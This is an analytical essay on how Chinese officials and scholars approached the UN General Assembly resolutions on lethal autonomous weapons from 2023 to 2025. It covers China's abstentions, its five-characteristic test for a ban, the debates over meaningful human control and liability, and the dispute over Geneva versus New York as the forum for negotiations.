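# Chinese scholarship on autonomous weapons after the UN General Assembly resolutions, 2023 to 2025

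## How the debate reached the General Assembly and how China voted

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have debated them for more than a decade, at first mainly in Geneva and since 2023 also in the United Nations General Assembly in New York. China supports a treaty that would ban some of these weapons, but only once conditions are ripe. It abstained when the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the subject in 2023, and again when the full Assembly voted in 2024. Chinese academics and think-tank researchers have written about the questions diplomats are debating: what counts as an autonomous weapon, how much control people must keep over it, whether existing law is enough, and where states should negotiate new rules.

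States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Some use the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the laws of war. Secretary-General António Guterres cited it in his report to the Assembly, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It defines an autonomous weapons system as one designed to "select and engage one or more targets" without needing a person to intervene after activation. An armed drone flown by remote control falls outside the definition because a soldier picks the target and fires. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may know the area it will search and the kind of object it will strike, but not which vehicle or which people. Read literally, the definition could also cover automatic air and missile defences that armies have used for decades, which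 several states want to exclude. The definition does not include the word "lethal", and this omission bears on one of the two reasons China gave for abstaining.

### Consensus in Geneva, majorities in New York

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work, and China has taken part in its meetings since 2017. Both the treaty's parties and the GGE decide by consensus, so a text is adopted only if no participating state objects. This rule appeals to military powers because other states cannot outvote them. It also lets any state that wants no new rules at all, such as Russia, block them. In November 2023, Russia's delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that Russia opposed any legally binding instrument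 on these weapons and any moratorium on developing them (United Nations, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023).

In Geneva, an objection like that can stop a treaty. In the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has a vote and a majority can pass a resolution of this kind, that objection amounted to one of five votes against. Such a resolution is not binding, but the Assembly can ask for reports, convene meetings and eventually open treaty negotiations. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for completing that process. At the same United Nations meeting, Cuba was still complaining that states had pushed that treaty through by a premature vote, without consensus.

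Disarmament drafts go through two votes. The First Committee, on which every member state sits, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. Attendance varies and some governments change their minds, so the two totals seldom match.

The push for a deadline came from outside both forums. In October 2023 Guterres and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. In the 2024 United Nations report, Guterres called for a prohibition on systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in armed conflict), and for regulation of all other autonomous weapons. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach. The Assembly did not include the 2026 deadline in any of the three resolutions that followed.

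### The first resolution, 2023

The draft that reached the First Committee that autumn was modest, and the final text, resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), did not open negotiations. In it, the UN General Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the problem, "in particular" through the Geneva experts. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and report back, and to invite views from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. It also put the subject on the next year's agenda.

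The committee adopted the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China abstained, along with North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. On 22 December the full UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

China explained its position on the day of the committee vote. Its delegate, Zhang Junjie, told the United Nations committee that China would support negotiating a legally binding instrument to prohibit fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right". He partly specified these conditions, saying that states would first have to reach a common understanding on several issues, such as the characteristics that define lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). He objected to the draft on the grounds that the CCW was the proper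 venue and that a new discussion in the Assembly would harm the existing process. He also objected that the draft neglected the word "lethal" and so confused LAWS with autonomous weapons systems, which China regards as a different concept.

China's objection to the venue does not by itself explain its vote. As Zhang remarked, many countries had taken the same position. The United States, Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea all told the committee that the Geneva process should stay central, yet all five voted for the draft. The American delegate welcomed a report that might help the Geneva experts and, in the same speech, ruled out a parallel process. The remaining explanations for China's different vote are a stronger fear of where the Assembly might go next or the complaint about "lethal".

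The votes on single paragraphs offer a little more evidence. States voted separately on eleven of them, and China abstained on ten. It voted for the one on the "serious challenges and concerns" that new military technologies raise. It abstained on the opening paragraph, which affirms that international law applies to "autonomous weapons systems", although a few months later it told the Secretary-General that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, LAWS included. The quarrel there was probably with the name of the weapon and not with the law. (The paragraph also mentions human rights law, which may have played a part.)

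### The Secretary-General's report and China's reply

In July 2024, Guterres published the report that the Assembly had requested, as A/79/88. Its annexes reproduce the views received by 25 May: 43 replies from member and observer states, two joint statements by groups of states, a reply from the European Union, one from the ICRC and 28 entries under civil society. China, Russia, the United States, India and Israel all replied. Scientists had also been invited to submit views, but the report's table of contents lists no Chinese university or think tank by name.

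Guterres summarised the states' views in the body of the report without taking sides, then drew his own conclusions. He found widespread recognition that human control is essential for accountability and for compliance with the law. He wrote that machines with the power and discretion to kill people were "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and that international law should ban them. He repeated the call for a treaty by 2026. He supported discussions in both Geneva and New York, urging the Geneva experts to fulfil their mandate quickly and the Assembly to keep considering the matter, perhaps through informal consultations.

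In its reply, which begins on page 36, China first recalled its part in the Geneva talks and the Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced in October 2023. It then urged all parties to prevent a new arms race and opposed the use of LAWS to pursue "absolute military superiority and hegemony", before making four points.

China held that the CCW framework is the appropriate forum and that states must uphold consensus in matters of international security. It credited the Geneva experts with eleven guiding principles and a substantive report in 2023, and warned that any "hasty attempt to start over again" elsewhere could widen differences and undo what states had already agreed. Egypt told the United Nations that the same years of talks had made minimal progress, and blamed states that believe they can keep an absolute advantage in the field.

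China's point about definitions matters most because it turns "when the conditions are right" into a sequence of steps. China argued that states should first agree on the key elements and technical characteristics of LAWS, then use that agreement as the basis for control measures and a binding instrument. It also argued that they should not discuss the weapons apart from their lethality, since doing so would depart from the original aim of humanitarian arms control and stall the talks further. Several other states replied that negotiations could begin without an exact definition, and some noted that one could emerge while states drafted the prohibitions. If states must first adopt a definition by consensus, any one of them can delay the start of negotiations without opposing a treaty. China did not describe its position this way, and its reply does not prove that it intends to cause delay.

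China was more open on the law than Russia, which had told the First Committee that existing law needed no updating. In its answer, China accepted that international humanitarian law, including the Geneva Conventions and their two Additional Protocols, applies in full. But it saw "considerable uncertainty" over whether that law is adequate to LAWS at their present level of development, such as whether these systems can tell civilians from combatants and weigh proportionality on a battlefield. China asked for further study and, in the meantime, for responsible innovation and preventive measures to minimise harm to civilians.

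Its last point was that states should manage the weapons in tiers, because a blanket ban would undermine legitimate defence and the peaceful use of the technology. China proposed sorting LAWS into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones, and has put forward five characteristics for the unacceptable class. For that class it suggested a legal instrument modelled on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, a 1995 CCW protocol that outlawed lasers designed to blind. The proposal resembles Guterres's two-tier approach, but Guterres would place both tiers in a binding instrument, while China mentioned a legal instrument only for the weapons it would prohibit. For the rest, it asked for "necessary risk mitigation measures".

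### The votes of 2024 and 2025

The Assembly went further in its next resolution, 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It called on the Geneva experts to complete their mandate "preferably by the end of 2025", a year ahead of the CCW review conference to which they were due to report, and noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a binding instrument. It also decided to hold two days of informal consultations in New York, open to every state and to international organisations, the ICRC and civil society. It described these as complementing the work in Geneva and invited the chair of the Geneva group to brief the participants. The consultations took place in May 2025.

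That care did not settle the argument over venue. The disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will lists the plenary votes on individual paragraphs in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). The paragraph that set the two days in New York passed by 134 votes to 3, with 21 abstentions, while one that merely called for a comprehensive and inclusive approach passed by 152 to none, with 9 abstentions. The First Committee had adopted the whole draft by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 2 December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In the UN General Assembly roll-call for December, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. China abstained, as did India, Israel, Iran, Poland, the three Baltic states and Ukraine, so its abstention that year did not align it with any particular bloc.

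On 24 December, the Assembly also adopted resolution 79/239, on artificial intelligence in the military domain generally. According to a United Nations press summary of the draft, it asked the Secretary-General to gather views on areas "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" and to catalogue existing and emerging proposals for norms. China explained its vote on the LAWS draft, but Reaching Critical Will does not list it among the delegations that explained a vote on the military AI text.

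The 2025 resolution, 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), was shorter and more cautious. It called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the "set of elements for an instrument" that the Geneva experts were developing, "with a view to future negotiations". It ordered no new consultations in New York. A year earlier the Assembly had noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations. Now it noted his calls to "commence" them, and added his remark that the work in Geneva was moving in the right direction. The First Committee vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, dates that vote to 6 November. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

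| Resolution | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023), LAWS | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Abstained in committee; plenary vote unconfirmed |
| 79/62 (2024), LAWS | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Abstained in plenary; committee vote unconfirmed |
| 79/239 (2024), military AI | 165, 2, 6 | 159, 2, 5 | Unconfirmed |
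| 80/57 (2025), LAWS | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Unconfirmed |

The table says "unconfirmed" where the published tallies give totals without naming states. China probably abstained on all the LAWS texts, since its stated position hardly changed in these years. There is no similar basis for guessing how it voted on the texts about military AI in general.

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that China explained its vote on the LAWS draft again in 2024 and 2025. The list names the speakers but does not give their arguments, so China's reasons for those two years have to be inferred from its other statements, including its reply to the Secretary-General and an October 2025 statement by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the October statement, the ministry called the CCW the most appropriate forum and supported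 negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", the same condition as in Zhang's speech two years earlier.

By 2025 the resolutions had gone some way towards meeting one of his two objections, as the Assembly was directing nearly all the work to Geneva. This satisfied some doubters, including India, which had voted against the first draft and abstained on the second but voted in favour in 2025. In its explanation of vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns but insisted, as China does, that the CCW is the right forum. The sponsors made no concession on his other objection, and resolution 80/57 still uses the term "autonomous weapons systems", without the word "lethal", except in its title and in references to the Geneva talks.

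## What should count as an autonomous weapon, and how much human control is enough

China proposes to ban some autonomous weapons, but how much it is offering depends on which weapons it means. It explains this most fully in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), a three-page submission to the Geneva experts. The paper lists five characteristics of "unacceptable" weapons, which China first proposed in 2018.

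### The five characteristics

An unacceptable weapon, as China describes it, has:

- **Lethality**: it carries a payload sufficient to kill.
- **Autonomy**: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination**: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing**: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution**: it learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expect.

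China suggested a treaty to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with only four would not be banned. More characteristics could be added, since they should "include but not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban.

Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. They must also comply with the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which require distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm and taking precautions.

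Some weapons are neither "unacceptable" nor "acceptable" under China's definitions. For example, a weapon that attacks only tanks is not "unacceptable", because it does not kill indiscriminately, but if nobody can suspend it after launch, it is not "acceptable" either. China did not explain what should happen to such a weapon.

### A worked example

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. An operator might launch one to attack armoured vehicles, after marking out a search area and setting a one-hour time limit. The munition's software would select a vehicle and steer the munition at it without the operator's approval, but the operator could watch its progress and call it back any time before impact.

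This munition is lethal, because it carries enough explosive to kill. It probably does not count as fully autonomous, since the operator can intervene throughout, although someone could object that watching a machine is not the same as controlling it. The operator can also terminate the attack. The munition does not kill indiscriminately, because it ignores everything except armoured vehicles. Its software might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, but that is different from attacking whatever it finds. It does not evolve, because its software stays the same after launch. It therefore has one of the five characteristics, or two if watching does not count as control, and falls well outside China's ban.

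If an enemy jammed the radio link, the operator could no longer call the munition back. It would then be lethal, unsupervised and impossible to stop, and the ban would still not cover it.

By the Red Cross definition, the munition is an autonomous weapon with or without the radio link, because nobody has to act after launch, even if the link would allow it. This does not make the munition illegal. The ICRC's *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), a Chinese-language statement of its views, explains that a broad definition covering some existing weapons lets people judge which of those are legally and ethically acceptable, and which new developments might cause problems.

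Guterres's proposed ban depends partly on human control, so the operator's supervision should mean that states would regulate the munition rather than ban it. But in his 2024 report, which the UN also published in Chinese as *致命自主武器系统*, he added the moral limit that machines must never target people autonomously. A version that targeted soldiers would violate that limit even if the operator could recall it. The version that targets vehicles is a harder case because vehicles usually have people inside.

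| Hypothetical munition | China's proposed ban | Red Cross definition | Guterres's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts vehicles; operator can recall it | Does not apply | Autonomous weapon | Regulate |
| Hunts vehicles; nobody can recall it | Does not apply, but the weapon is not "acceptable" either | Autonomous weapon | Depends partly on whether limits set before launch count as control |
| Hunts people; operator can recall it | Does not apply | Autonomous weapon | Crosses his moral line, which his wording of the ban does not mention |

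### Two proposals with two tiers

In their replies to Guterres, many states endorsed banning some systems and regulating others. Perrin (2025) notes in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* that the Assembly's resolution of December 2024 also mentions this approach. But states disagree about which systems to ban and which to regulate, and about who should police the regulated ones.

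In the United Nations report, states said a weapon might be unable to comply with the law because it is inherently indiscriminate, cannot tell combatants from civilians, or has effects that nobody can reliably predict or limit. Any one of these would be a serious defect. China's test has five requirements, including indiscriminate killing and unpredictable learning, and neither of these is enough without the rest.

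For weapons outside the ban, some states proposed limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the number of strikes. Some wanted a person to approve every use of force. China asked for training, risk reduction and "necessary human-machine interaction", but said that countries should decide on their own measures based on their national situation. An army that bought a loitering munition would then largely decide for itself how closely to supervise it. China also suggested that states might write ethical norms first.

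### How Chinese researchers define the weapons

Chinese researchers have partly adopted the government's definition and partly filled in what it leaves out. A working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) compiled a glossary, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Its entry on autonomous weapons consists of three paragraphs quoted from the government's 2022 working paper, and the group also repeated the five characteristics. These entries cite that paper but no General Assembly resolution.

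The glossary is more useful on the distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons, which China had asked the Geneva experts to draw. CISS defines automatic control as operation according to a predetermined pattern, and autonomous control as the ability to make decisions in an unstructured environment, following certain control strategies but without human intervention. By these definitions, a ship's gun that fires at any object approaching above a set speed would be automatic, and the loitering munition, which has to search a landscape and choose a target, would be autonomous. Some states made a similar argument to the United Nations for excluding older air and missile defences, whose deterministic algorithms always produce the same response to the same input.

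The argument over the word "lethal" is harder to settle by agreeing on definitions. China defends the term partly by arguing that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. Several states told the United Nations that the term has no basis in humanitarian law and that lethality depends on how a weapon is used. Austria added that the law protects civilians from injury as well as death.

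China's choice of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a model weakens its case for covering only lethal weapons. Blinding lasers do not kill, yet the CCW's parties banned them. If that ban serves the treaty's purpose, it is hard to see why a ban on autonomous weapons would have to be limited to lethal ones. The word "lethal" is easier to defend on practical grounds, because it keeps the talks to a manageable set of weapons, and China did warn that a broader discussion would raise more disagreements.

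Chinese writing uses the terminology more loosely than China's complaint about the 2023 resolution implied. China's 2022 paper divided "autonomous weapons systems" into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and listed lethality as one characteristic of the unacceptable kind. A law article by Wang Zhitao of the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, also leaves "lethal" out of its title, *论自主武器的人道主义规制* ("On the humanitarian regulation of autonomous weapons") (Wang, 2024). This may just be shorthand, but it suggests that the word matters more to China's diplomats than to at least one of its scholars.

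### How much control is enough

Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) observe in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* that states disagree about the form and degree of human control as well as the definition of an autonomous weapon. The dominant phrase in the academic debate is "meaningful human control". It reflects the worry that a person could be nominally in charge but have no real influence, for example by pressing "approve" on every target a computer suggests.

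According to CISS, the Tsinghua group cautioned that the phrase is a concept scholars developed in their papers, not an official military term. The group understands it to mean that humans confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target, when it aims and before it strikes, so that the decision does not rest on sensors and software alone.

This is a stricter standard than the government's. The loitering munition would fail it, because nobody confirms the target before the munition dives. Under China's working paper it could be acceptable, since the operator can suspend the attack at any time. Specialists call the first kind of control having a person "in the loop", where the weapon needs approval to attack, and the second having a person "on the loop", where it attacks unless someone objects. The difference matters in a fast attack, because an operator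 with two seconds to object may not manage it.

The glossary explains what a term means and should not be read as a call for the Chinese army to adopt that standard. In the entry on "intelligent weapons", which draws on two decades of Chinese scholarship, the group asked only that humans keep the necessary capability to intervene as weapons become more autonomous.

Wang defends meaningful human control on Kantian grounds, arguing that because people have dignity and bear moral responsibility, a human being should supervise the use of these weapons. But he thinks the concept is still too vague to serve as a basis for regulation. He argues that scholars treat its elements in isolation and that regulation concentrates too heavily on the process of operating the weapon. He proposes grading and categorising weapons, using a theory of distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Sharkey is known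 for ranking weapons by how much a person decides, from choosing every target to choosing none, and Wang's grades presumably build on that ranking.

Grading weapons fits government policy, since China asked for "tiered and categorized regulation" in 2022. But Wang, a scholar at the party's school, argues for a broader legal commitment than the government's proposed ban on unacceptable weapons. He would make meaningful human control a binding legal principle in a new protocol to the CCW and use it to guide the regulation of autonomous weapons generally. The abstract of his article does not mention the General Assembly.

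Even the Chinese translation of "meaningful human control" is unsettled. Wang uses 有意义的人类控制, a literal translation. The UN's translators use 人实际控制, which is closer to "actual human control" and arguably makes the concept's purpose clearer.

Some of the states that answered Guterres were more concrete than the glossary or Wang's abstract. In the United Nations report, they said that to have control, people would need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, room to exercise legal judgement, and the ability to limit the weapon's targets, area and duration, change its task and switch it off. Other states objected to any single standard. By this list, being able to recall the munition is only part of control, and much of the rest depends on what the operator knew and decided before launch.

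At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2025, participants widely held that life-and-death decisions should always remain in human hands, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2025). Chinese officials and scholars could accept this principle without settling what counts as an autonomous weapon or how much human control is enough. Someone who wants a person to approve each strike could agree with it, and so could someone who thinks a person makes the decision by launching the weapon.

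### Humanitarian law and responsibility

There is little dispute that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether it is enough. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls the rules of humanitarian law technology-neutral, meaning that they bind an army whatever weapon it uses. Some states told Guterres that the existing rules are enough, others wanted a common understanding of how they apply before anyone drafted new ones, and others wanted a treaty to fill the gaps. China told him it was uncertain whether the existing rules were enough.

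Chinese legal scholars seem more willing to find gaps in the law. Wang believes that meaningful human control would work well alongside the existing rules on distinction and proportionality, but only once states give it legal status. *Attributing Legal Liability for Violations Involving Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a Chinese-language article in the *Journal of Chinese Legal Studies*, starts from a different problem: who is legally responsible for unlawful harm. Little Chinese legal writing on autonomous weapons from these years is openly available, so these two articles are weak evidence of views across the field.

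Suppose the loitering munition mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills the passengers. The state that used it can be responsible under international law, but convicting a person of a war crime generally requires proof of a guilty state of mind. An operator who had good reason to think the area was empty of civilians may not have had one. The same could be true of the commander who approved the mission and the engineer who trained the software. Lawyers call it a responsibility gap when people have died unlawfully and no individual is clearly guilty.

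*Attributing Legal Liability for Violations Involving Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that holding only states and individuals responsible cannot close the gap, and that manufacturers should be liable too. Because treaties mainly bind states, not companies, this would require rules in international treaties, national legislation and firms' own compliance systems. The article also treats a clearer definition of the weapons as a key step towards assigning liability. Its abstract, like Wang's, does not mention the General Assembly.

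Manufacturer liability makes most sense when the weapon was defective. If the software could not tell a bus from an armoured vehicle in ordinary daylight, the company that sold it is an obvious party to sue. Such liability helps less when the weapon worked as specified but the army used it somewhere unsuitable. China poses a further difficulty because the state owns the main arms makers, so a claim against the manufacturer may end up being a claim against the government.

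Several states gave the United Nations a simpler answer, that commanders are responsible for all force used under their command, whether a soldier or a machine carries out the order. This gives commanders a strong reason not to use weapons they do not understand. Holding manufacturers responsible too could weaken that incentive if it gave commanders someone else to blame. But the rule does not settle whether a commander who took reasonable care deserves punishment. Some states also worried that autonomous weapons would undermine command responsibility.

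### Would the five-part test ban anything?

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, thinks China's test would ban very little. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article for the law-of-war centre at the US military academy West Point, he argues that requiring all five characteristics at once excludes a wide range of emerging weapons. Many of those weapons might still fail to distinguish civilians or to judge proportionality in a crowded place. He adds that partial autonomy makes it harder to establish who is accountable. (Mako also reports that China abstained in the First Committee's vote of November 2025, which the published totals do not show.)

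The worked example supports him. The ban would not cover even a munition that nobody can recall, unless it also attacked regardless of target and learned in ways its makers did not expect. It is hard to think of an army that would want such a weapon. Indiscriminate weapons are already unlawful, so the ban would cover only weapons that armies may not use anyway. A treaty could still be worth having, because it could also forbid states to transfer the weapons, as the blinding laser protocol does, but it would restrict very little that armies might otherwise do.

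Mako goes too far in suggesting that a weapon outside the ban needs only "appropriate" human involvement. The 2022 paper is stricter on its face, since it requires that people always have control of an acceptable weapon and be able to suspend it at any time. Taken seriously, this requirement would rule out munitions that can't be recalled, but nobody outside the country concerned would enforce it.

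Mako's point about secrecy is therefore more damaging. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 of that treaty requires it to review the legality of new weapons. He complains that China reveals very little about these reviews, though he says the same of other major powers, and states do not have to publish the results. Wang proposes international as well as domestic review, which would partly address this complaint if China agreed to it.

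Mako also claims that China is developing many of the weapons its test would leave out, but he does not name one. *Silver Tongued* (Ellis, 2026), a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, offers some indirect support. Ellis coded 15 Chinese documents on autonomous weapons for international audiences and 16 for domestic ones line by line. She concluded that China deliberately presents itself abroad as committed to regulation while preserving flexibility at home. She inferred this motive from how China talks about the weapons, which cannot show which weapons the test was designed to protect. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) also found that China supported a ban while promoting a narrow understanding of the weapons.

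Chinese delegates to the Geneva talks reject the word "narrow". In interviews with researchers about the 2018 version of the list, they said that rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, the five characteristics describe a weapon that is likely to exist soon, and states should ban it before anyone builds it. States took a similar step with blinding lasers, which they prohibited before any army had used them widely.

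The delegates are probably right about autonomy. Technical progress could also make evolution more common if armies field weapons that keep learning after deployment. But better sensors and software should, if anything, make a weapon less likely to kill indiscriminately, which would move it further from China's ban. Designers mostly decide whether anyone can stop a weapon, except where jamming makes that impossible. The delegates' argument would work well for a ban on all lethal weapons that operate without human control, but much less well for a ban that covers only those that also have the other three characteristics.

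In 2022 China left room to change the test by inviting more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution, because the technology was still developing. But when China (2025) described its work on military AI to the CCW's parties, it referred to its earlier position papers, and by early 2026 Mako had seen no new Chinese working paper in the Geneva talks.

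## Where and when rules should be negotiated

In 2020, three years before the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, the Chinese researchers Long Kun and Xu Nengwu favoured negotiations led by the CCW but did not count on them to succeed. They advised China to gain influence in the talks while preparing for them to fail. This advice is prudent, but if China followed it, outside observers would find it hard to tell whether China wanted a treaty.

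### Why the Geneva talks divided

Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su examined why governments in Geneva disagreed so sharply about human control. They drew on 21 interviews with members of national delegations, notes from six GGE meetings they observed, and documents states had submitted. Tsinghua's CISS published their study in January 2023, so it too predates the resolutions, and it does not discuss the Assembly as a forum.

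They described two opposing camps. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted voluntary principles and "good practices". These governments held that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that better technology would reduce the remaining risks. Thirteen developing states, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and the Philippines, wanted a binding ban to keep machines from targeting people. They also wanted the law to guarantee that autonomous weapons are predictable, reliable and explainable. Six of the thirteen had first joined forces in 2021, frustrated with the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries that struggled to agree on a common position.

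The authors traced the split to unequal weapons research and negotiating resources, and to different experiences of weapons testing. Rich countries have invested in military automation since the 1970s and expect it to make strikes faster and more precise and to save their soldiers' lives. Countries that cannot afford the data, the research or the platforms fear falling further behind, so a treaty that restrains everyone suits them better.

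Resources also affect which positions a government can easily support. Some governments sent a single delegate or an intern to the talks, and one official told the researchers that many countries did not consider these weapons a priority. Such a delegation will struggle to work out how much human control is appropriate, because that takes lawyers and engineers. It can support a ban more easily, especially with help from campaign groups, whose staff some governments appointed as advisers.

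Palestine's delegation feared that advanced countries would build autonomous weapons and test them in other countries, as they had with other weapons. The United States, Britain and France all tested nuclear weapons in the South Pacific, and a Russian general said in 2017 that Russia had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria.

This account is plausible, although the two interviews the authors cite on priorities and resentment date from April 2017. It also does little to explain China, which they place in neither camp. China has a large weapons industry, like the first camp, and says it wants a treaty, like the second.

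To assess the prospects for a treaty, the authors looked at the protocol on blinding lasers, China's model for its own proposed ban. They thought the protocol could be seen as a victory of moral politics over power politics, but stressed that it covers very little, since an army might still fire a powerful laser at a satellite. They warned against treating it as evidence that states would ban autonomous weapons altogether. They thought moral pressure might produce a new protocol, but one without strict requirements for human control.

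Two months later, Zhu reached a similarly cautious view with other colleagues in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (Zhu, Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They compared three approaches: borrowing from older arms control, banning lethal autonomous weapons entirely, and setting standards for how the technology develops. They concluded that none could dominate in the short term.

### The case for Geneva and the reply to it

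Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, explains that China promotes the GGE because it includes the major powers. Those powers all sit in the General Assembly too, so their participation alone is not a reason to prefer the GGE. A stronger version of the argument is that rules matter only if the states with the most advanced weapons accept them, and those states are more likely to accept a text they helped write and could have blocked.

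Consensus is supposed to secure that acceptance, but the acceptance it secures is political, not legally binding. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the blinding laser protocol. A major power could therefore allow a protocol on autonomous weapons to be adopted in Geneva and never ratify it.

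The Tsinghua interviews give some support to China's warning against a second forum, because a government that can send only an intern to Geneva is unlikely to staff two sets of negotiations. But if the aim is to include small states, New York may be the better single venue, since nearly all of them already have diplomats there.

Critics of the CCW object to its limited membership and to the veto that consensus gives each party. More than sixty UN members are not parties, so they have no vote in Geneva on weapons that other armies might use on their territory. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that many people think other forums could speed up progress towards an international instrument.

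Blocking in Geneva has also extended to procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting only if the other parties restricted observers, and that the parties met informally instead. Russia raised the matter again in 2026 at the committee preparing the review conference. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), the Russian delegate accepted non-governmental groups only if they avoided "politicized" statements and made no accusations against states.

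Britain also defended Geneva at the New York consultations of May 2025, where it helped to lead a joint statement calling the CCW the international community's best chance of an outcome. According to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, the statement was meant to prevent discussion elsewhere. A preference for Geneva is therefore weak evidence about whether a government wants a treaty, because some governments prefer it in order to get a treaty that the major powers will join, while others want a forum that will not produce one.

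States that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate a treaty outside it, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Most of the world's states joined that ban, but China, Russia and the United States did not. People who think the ban worked will worry less about negotiating without those three, while those who think a ban is pointless unless it covers the largest arsenals have a reason to keep negotiating in the CCW, however slow it is.

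### What Chinese researchers proposed in 2024 and 2025

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) contains the clearest Chinese proposal from these years. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, published it in November 2025 in reply to an article by the analyst Melanie Sisson. Xiao writes about military AI in general and starts with China and the United States. She does not mention the CCW or the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons.

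Xiao diagnoses a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. When one state arms for its own protection, others cannot be sure of its intentions and arm in turn, and everyone ends up less safe. Xiao sees the same pattern in AI, where there is no binding treaty, each government suspects the other, and American export controls look to Beijing like an attempt to contain China. If she is right, moving the talks to New York would not help much, because the governments would still mistrust each other.

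Xiao wants the two governments to treat their competition as manageable and to begin with technical discussions among academics on questions such as which risks are most serious. She says the governments should tell each other which areas are too sensitive for cooperation, stop adding to that list, and work together on less sensitive matters such as safety principles and best practices. She also wants official channels to stay open in a crisis. Her model is the understanding between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that humans must always control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

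Two leaders set that precedent without waiting for other governments, and no third country could veto it. But it covers a single decision that both governments already had strong reasons to keep in human hands. Rules for autonomous weapons on a battlefield are harder to agree on, because an army may gain an advantage by removing human control. A bilateral understanding would also not bind Russia, Israel or any other producer.

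An intermediate measure, such as a list of forbidden targets, might be possible. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su pointed out that the major powers had no agreement on certain sensitive targets, and that an AI-enabled weapon might strike a dam, a power station or a hospital by mistake. Xiao's approach could produce a limited measure of this kind, although she does not propose a list.

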